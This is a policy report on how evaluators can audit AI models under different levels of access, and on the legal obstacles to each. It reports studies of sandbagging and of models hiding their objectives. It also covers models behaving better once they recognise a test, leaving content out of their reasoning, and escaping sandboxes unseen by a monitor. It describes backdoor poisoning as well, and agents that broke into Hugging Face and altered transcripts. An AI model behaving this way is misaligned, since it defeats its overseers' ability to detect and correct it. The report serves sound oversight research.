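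In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret aim of giving whatever answers it believed an automated grader would reward, whether or not they served the user. Four teams that did not know the aim then investigated the model. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the aim using interpretability tools, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and did not discover the aim.

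One team's failure is weak evidence. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show which mattered more. Marks and colleagues had planted the aim partly by training the model on documents about the grader's quirks, and those documents were still in the data for the teams to find. If a model went wrong by accident, its training data might contain no such documents.

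### Behavioural tests

A behavioural test gives a model a chance to misbehave and records what it does. An evaluator might ask an AI agent to speed up a program, leave a safety check where the agent could delete it, and count how often it does so over several hundred runs. The test detects misconduct that the model commits while the evaluator is watching. It needs only black-box access, and for a released model an ordinary paid account can be enough.

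Tests that need no activations or training data already find serious problems. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, made unauthorised attacks on software that other programs depend on, more often than the company's earlier models did.

A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI put an AI agent in a sealed environment on its own research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, inferred one operator's identity, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. Earlier sabotage tests of Claude models had given encouraging results, but AISI warned that its method might miss a sophisticated model that sabotages work only when confident of success.

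Better technique can get much more out of the same access. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained each version not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and listed ten guesses about its planted behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised that to 58 per cent. It used another model to write many varied openings, which the investigated model continued as plain text instead of replying in the usual chat format. The three most successful tools were all black-box, and they outperformed every tool that read or changed activations.

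These figures come from planted behaviours in a model released in 2024, and the investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. A stronger investigator, or a human specialist, might make better use of the activations. Still, an evaluator with limited means to negotiate has good reason to secure the black-box tools before asking for deeper access.

Evaluation tools that drop the chat format or write the beginning of the model's reply need more than an ordinary account, which usually allows neither. A developer can add both functions to a private interface without exposing the model's weights. An access agreement should name both functions.

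The first legal obstacle to testing a released model is its terms of use, which may restrict automated probing. If a developer agrees to a test of an unreleased model, the confidentiality terms determine whether the result can be made public.

### Review of written reasoning

Most leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and reviewers can read it for signs of intent. If a model gives a wrong answer about computer security, it may have made a mistake. A note in its reasoning that a high score could lead to restrictions would suggest that it failed on purpose.

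*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, compares automated monitors that saw different parts of a model's work. Monitors that read only the reasoning did surprisingly well compared with those that saw only the actions and final answers, although monitors that saw everything generally did best. Longer reasoning also tended to make a model easier to monitor.

Reviewers need the full text of the model's reasoning. Developers commonly show customers only a summary, partly because a competitor could train its own model on the original. The first legal obstacle is therefore trade secret protection, and a confidentiality agreement can address it fairly easily.

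Evaluators can learn more if they can edit a model's reasoning as well as read it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that did this and measured how often OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test, the rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages in another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Some of o3's good behaviour therefore depended on its belief that it was being tested, which a test of outputs alone could not have established.

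Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended investing in this kind of review but warned that it was imperfect and might be fragile. By December 2026 there was evidence to support that warning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

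The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models that AISI tested earlier had managed only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI explicitly told the models to leave the content out, so the test does not show how often they omit things unprompted.

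In another experiment, the institute told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64 per cent of runs. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of its attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. If the refusal rate was the same in that sandbox, about 16 per cent of all runs there ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught almost every case that required the most complicated actions. A government evaluator who cannot read a model's reasoning is in the same position as that monitor, so these results strengthen the case for giving evaluators the full text of that reasoning while it is still informative.

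### Probing and steering activations

Activations offer evidence about what a model leaves unwritten. The simplest tool for reading them is a linear probe, which turns the activations in one layer into a single score:

score = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + cₙaₙ

Here a₁ to aₙ are the layer's activations for one token, and c₁ to cₙ are coefficients that researchers fit to labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers. They treat a score above a chosen threshold as a warning. Steering changes the activations while the model runs. Researchers often calculate a direction, v, as the average difference in activations between two contrasting sets of prompts. They then replace the activations a with a + kv. A positive k strengthens the pattern that v represents, and a negative k suppresses it.

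The best-known results come from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's examination of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model wrote 0.8 per cent of the time that it might be in a test, and 6.5 per cent of the time its activations showed unwritten signs of recognising a test. If both rates applied to the same thousand test runs, a reader of the text would notice about 8 cases and miss about 65. With a newer tool that translates activations into sentences, Anthropic found unwritten signs 16 per cent of the time.

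When Anthropic suppressed the patterns in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 that are linked to recognising tests, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. An outside evaluator with only black-box access would probably have overestimated how well those models behave.

These figures depend on the developer's own interpretation of its model. A pattern that Anthropic labels as recognition of a test might partly reflect something else, such as an unusually formal prompt, and outsiders can check this only if they have the same tools. Apollo proposes giving outside evaluators the same kinds of access that a company's internal evaluators used, unless the company can show that an alternative works as well. Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from that rule, but the rule is reasonable. The European Commission's regulation on model access already lets officials demand employee-level access.

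Having the activations does not guarantee a correct answer. AISI learned this from a contest on detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. It ran the contest with researchers from Anthropic and FAR.AI, a research group. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models. Two sandbagged on at least one test. The other three did not, though two of those behaved in odd but harmless ways. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to work out which were which. It could read transcripts, vary the prompts and probe the activations, but not train the models.

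The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and declared only Cedar, which was sandbagging, fit for release. The probes had pointed to deliberate underperformance in one model and would have led to somewhat better predictions, but they also gave false alarms on harmless habits. The team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

White-box tools also had mixed results in AuditBench. On the models that were easiest to audit, five such tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations, they made almost no difference. Steering the models towards honesty lowered the success rate across the whole benchmark from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator could ignore good evidence from a tool, mistake it for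 noise or draw the wrong conclusion from it.

AISI was already cautious about white-box methods before its December findings. For *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), its researchers interviewed 25 experts from companies, governments, nonprofits and universities. Their summary describes white-box methods as a promising backstop, but not mature enough to make up for losses of oversight elsewhere. Developers have started using simple probes in some products, while more advanced techniques remain experimental.

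The December findings make white-box access more valuable, because evaluators need some evidence about the work a model does without writing it down, but they do not make white-box tools more reliable. An evaluator that can get only one kind of access should still ask for the full reasoning text, which is easier to interpret and carries less risk for the developer. But it should start negotiating for access to activations now, because setting up a secure connection and learning to use the tools on a particular model take time. If it waits until written reasoning stops being useful, it will have nothing to replace it.

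The AI Office can probably order this access, but CAISI and AISI need the developer's agreement. A developer's first legal objection is likely to be trade secrecy. Evaluators can mostly address this by running the probes on the developer's servers and exporting only the scores.

### Fine-tuning to reveal hidden behaviour

Fine-tuning can reveal an ability that a model is withholding. Training on a single correct answer may lead the model to use a skill it already has, but is unlikely to teach it a new one. If the model's score rises from 40 to 80 per cent after such training, the evaluator has reason to think that it could have scored 80 per cent beforehand.

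The blue team in AISI's contest made a second attempt, with another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Its confidence that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25 to 96 per cent, and it became less suspicious of one of the honest models. But it lost confidence in its correct judgment about the other sandbagger, so it finished with two correct answers out of five. The team ran out of time to train that model on the hacking test where it was underperforming, which later analysis suggested would have exposed the sandbagging.

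In the study, training on one correct demonstration of the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score did not prove deception. Taylor, Black and colleagues therefore found it easier to remove sandbagging than to detect it. Removal may be enough for an evaluator measuring dangerous abilities, because the retrained model's score is a better guide to what it can do, whatever the reason for the earlier failure. An alignment evaluator, however, needs to know that reason.

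The contest involved only ten models, including five from a practice round, and a single blue team. The red team had also trained the sandbagging models directly, and a model that learned to sandbag on its own might be easier or harder to detect. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reported in January that AISI had seen models sandbag when prompted but had no evidence yet that they do so spontaneously.

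An evaluator can fine-tune a model without having its weights, by uploading examples through the developer's interface. AISI has long listed fine-tuning among its needs. The first legal obstacle is the contract, which has to specify who controls the modified model and who deletes it. The developer will worry about a copy that no longer refuses dangerous requests. The evaluator also has to consider whether its examples are classified, since they could make the new weights classified.

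### Comparing training checkpoints

Comparing checkpoints can show when an unwanted behaviour appeared, which testing only the finished model cannot. Suppose a model hides its mistakes in 2 per cent of test conversations at one checkpoint and 15 per cent at the next. The evaluator can then investigate what happened between them, such as a new batch of human ratings or a change in how the developer rewarded answers.

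Little published evidence supports this method. The closest is a study by Minder and colleagues (2025), which Sheshadri and colleagues cite. They fine-tuned a model on a narrow subject and compared its activations before and after, using text unrelated to that subject. The difference alone often revealed what the fine-tuning data was about. The traces largely faded when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training, as a developer normally would. They also tested only a single short stage of training, whereas a leading model goes through many long ones.

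The simplest version needs only black-box access to several checkpoints, which is part of AL1 on Charnock and colleagues' scale. Comparing activations needs white-box access to each checkpoint. OpenAI's promise of selected checkpoints to Apollo shows that a developer can provide them, but a developer that chooses which checkpoints to share could leave out the revealing ones. An evaluator should ask for checkpoints at fixed intervals and a list of all existing checkpoints.

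The main legal difficulty with checkpoints is timing. In the EU, a developer could argue that an early checkpoint falls under the AI Act's exemption for development before release. In the United States and Britain, access depends on the evaluator's agreement with the developer, and an agreement that covers only "models" may not make clear whether checkpoints count. Evaluators also cannot inspect checkpoints that the developer has deleted.

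### Training-data audits

The material that a training-data audit looks for can greatly affect a model's behaviour. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* summarises research in which discussion of AI in the training data made a model more misaligned, while adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI cut misaligned behaviour from 45 to 9 per cent. An auditor who understood how a dataset had such effects could recommend a fix as well as report the problem.

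The harmful part of a dataset can be tiny. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They added documents designed to plant a backdoor that a particular phrase would trigger. About 250 documents were enough at every size they tested, whereas researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the data.

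If a dataset of a billion documents contains 250 harmful ones, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1 in 400 chance of including any of them. AL3's breakdown of datasets would not help either. To have a realistic chance of finding them, an auditor has to search the whole dataset. Behavioural tests are also weak here, because an evaluator who does not know a backdoor's trigger phrase is unlikely to type it by accident. Jordan Taylor, the lead researcher on *Loss of Oversight*, considers isolated backdoors much harder to catch than hidden aims that the model is aware of.

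Even a complete search can fail, because harmful data may look harmless. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model try to produce data that would misalign a small research model and pass a screen much like Anthropic's own. Given enough attempts, it succeeded. The researchers deliberately made the contest one-sided, and Claude could practise against the screen. Screening is also only one of Anthropic's defences. Still, passing a screen is weak evidence that a dataset is safe.

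Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that some poisoned examples had little or no effect when they trained a model on them alone, but created a backdoor once they added clean examples of the same kind. In one experiment, the poisoned examples were lists of numbers meant to make the model answer in German. A model trained only on those lists never did so, and the effect grew as the proportion of clean lists increased, up to a point. An auditor who trained a small model on only a suspicious batch could therefore wrongly conclude that the batch was safe. The auditor needs to know what the developer mixed with the batch and in what proportions.

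These results weaken the case for using data audits to certify a model as safe, but they matter less when an auditor is trying to explain a known fault. If behavioural tests show that a model recommends one company's products, an auditor can search the data for that company's name without having to recognise harmful documents in general. Similarly, the successful teams in Marks and colleagues' experiment could use what they found in the model to decide what to look for in the data, and vice versa.

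An outside auditor may also have an advantage over the developer's own screen. Claude succeeded by practising against a screen it could test repeatedly, which someone trying to slip harmful data past an auditor's secret program could not do. This is a good reason for an audit agreement to limit what the developer logs, or to require that the search run in an enclave. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a related approach, in which a language model rates how likely a dataset is to cause broad misalignment and then flags the rows most likely to contribute.

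A trained model may also show signs of misalignment that screening the data would miss. The forum post *Emergent misalignment evident in activations* describes an experiment in which models were trained on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. Activations showed signs of misalignment when as little as 5 per cent of the data was bad, while the best behavioural tests detected a problem only when at least 50 per cent was bad. The experiment was small and used one kind of data, but it suggests that an auditor with access to both activations and data would catch more than an auditor with either alone.

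To be worthwhile, an audit must at least let the auditor run their own searches over the complete dataset, without taking a copy. With this level of access, the first legal obstacle is privacy law, which can apply even to reading the data. Copyright and the criminal law on possession become much more serious obstacles if the auditor takes documents away. The AI Office's power to demand an ordinary chatbot's data is also uncertain. Tlaie and Farrell point out that legislators have given auditors such access elsewhere. The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors access to the largest platforms' source code and relevant data, and independent reviews of high-risk medical devices often cover training data.

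### Staff, computing power and time

Some evaluators could not do this work even without legal barriers. The blue team in AISI's contest had the raw weights of all five models and needed neither legal advice nor a developer's permission, but it still misjudged three of them. Another two weeks would have helped the team more than further rights of access. Its first 160 person-hours equal a full week's work for four people, and evaluators have sometimes had less than a week with a new model.

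Staff are scarce as well. Anthropic's researchers audited a model that they had trained to sabotage, and they said their main limitation was that the sabotage was obvious. According to the January digest, such work shows that auditors can catch overt saboteurs only if people read the transcripts, because automated investigators alone miss subtle cases. CAISI's budget is too small to hire many people to read transcripts, and interpretability researchers can earn far more at the companies it tests.

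Computing power can also limit evaluations. AuditBench tested 13 combinations of tools on 56 models, with 16 runs each, for a total of 11,648 investigations. A government evaluator usually examines one model but may want to look for dozens of possible faults at several checkpoints. AISI has also found that agents achieve more when they can use more computing power, so a test that uses little of it can underestimate a model. For white-box work on a closed model, the developer normally supplies the machines, which it could otherwise use to serve customers.

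Deeper access also takes up the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues note that employees have to build the safeguards and supervise the evaluators, and that a long evaluation can disrupt a release. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard protocols to shorten negotiations. A developer that cites a staff shortage may really have one, but a developer that releases a major model every few months can plan for evaluators in advance.

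Several of these limits affected the investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. METR also found that the agents had altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. Its 91-page report does not mention activations or interpretability. A statutory right to inspect the model would have helped only if another rule had required OpenAI to keep it available.

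The methods might not have been ready anyway. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as long tasks in complex environments. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. Older methods can also go unused. In its report on the incident, OpenAI said that its system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running.

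Law and practice are hard to separate, though critics of new access laws can fairly argue that governments should first pay for staff and research. Clearance rules reduce the number of specialists an agency can use, short testing periods are often terms of an agreement, and without a duty to preserve models, investigators may have nothing to examine. Methods also improve with use. AuditBench and AISI's contest relied on public models well behind today's best, and researchers cannot learn whether their tools work on the leading closed models until they are allowed to test them on those models.

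An agency can prepare before it gets access. AISI's blue team developed most of its methods before its allotted time began. A government team could practise on public models, agree its search programs and train staff on the developer's tools, then use a short visit to work on the model itself.

### The six evaluations compared

For an unreleased model, CAISI and AISI need the developer's consent for each of the six evaluations, and the AI Office needs either consent or a valid order. The table lists the next legal obstacle after consent or an order.

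| Evaluation | What it can detect | Least access needed | Next legal obstacle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Misconduct during the test | Black-box; the best methods need control over the prompt format | Confidentiality terms; terms of use if the model is already public | The model may recognise the test |
| Review of written reasoning | Intentions the model writes down | The full reasoning text | Trade secret terms on keeping and publishing transcripts | Models can do more without writing it down |
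| Probing and steering activations | Unwritten signs of deception or of recognising a test | White-box, on the developer's servers | Trade secrets, because activations may reveal part of the weights | False alarms and immature tools |
| Fine-tuning | Abilities the model is withholding | A fine-tuning interface | Contract terms on the modified model; classification of the evaluator's examples | Honest models can improve too |
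| Comparing checkpoints | When a behaviour appeared | Black-box use of several checkpoints | The AI Act's exemption for development before release; the definition of "model" in an agreement | Little published evidence |
| Training-data audit | Material that may have caused a behaviour | Searches of the whole dataset, without a copy | Privacy law; copyright and criminal law if the auditor takes copies | Harmful data can look harmless |
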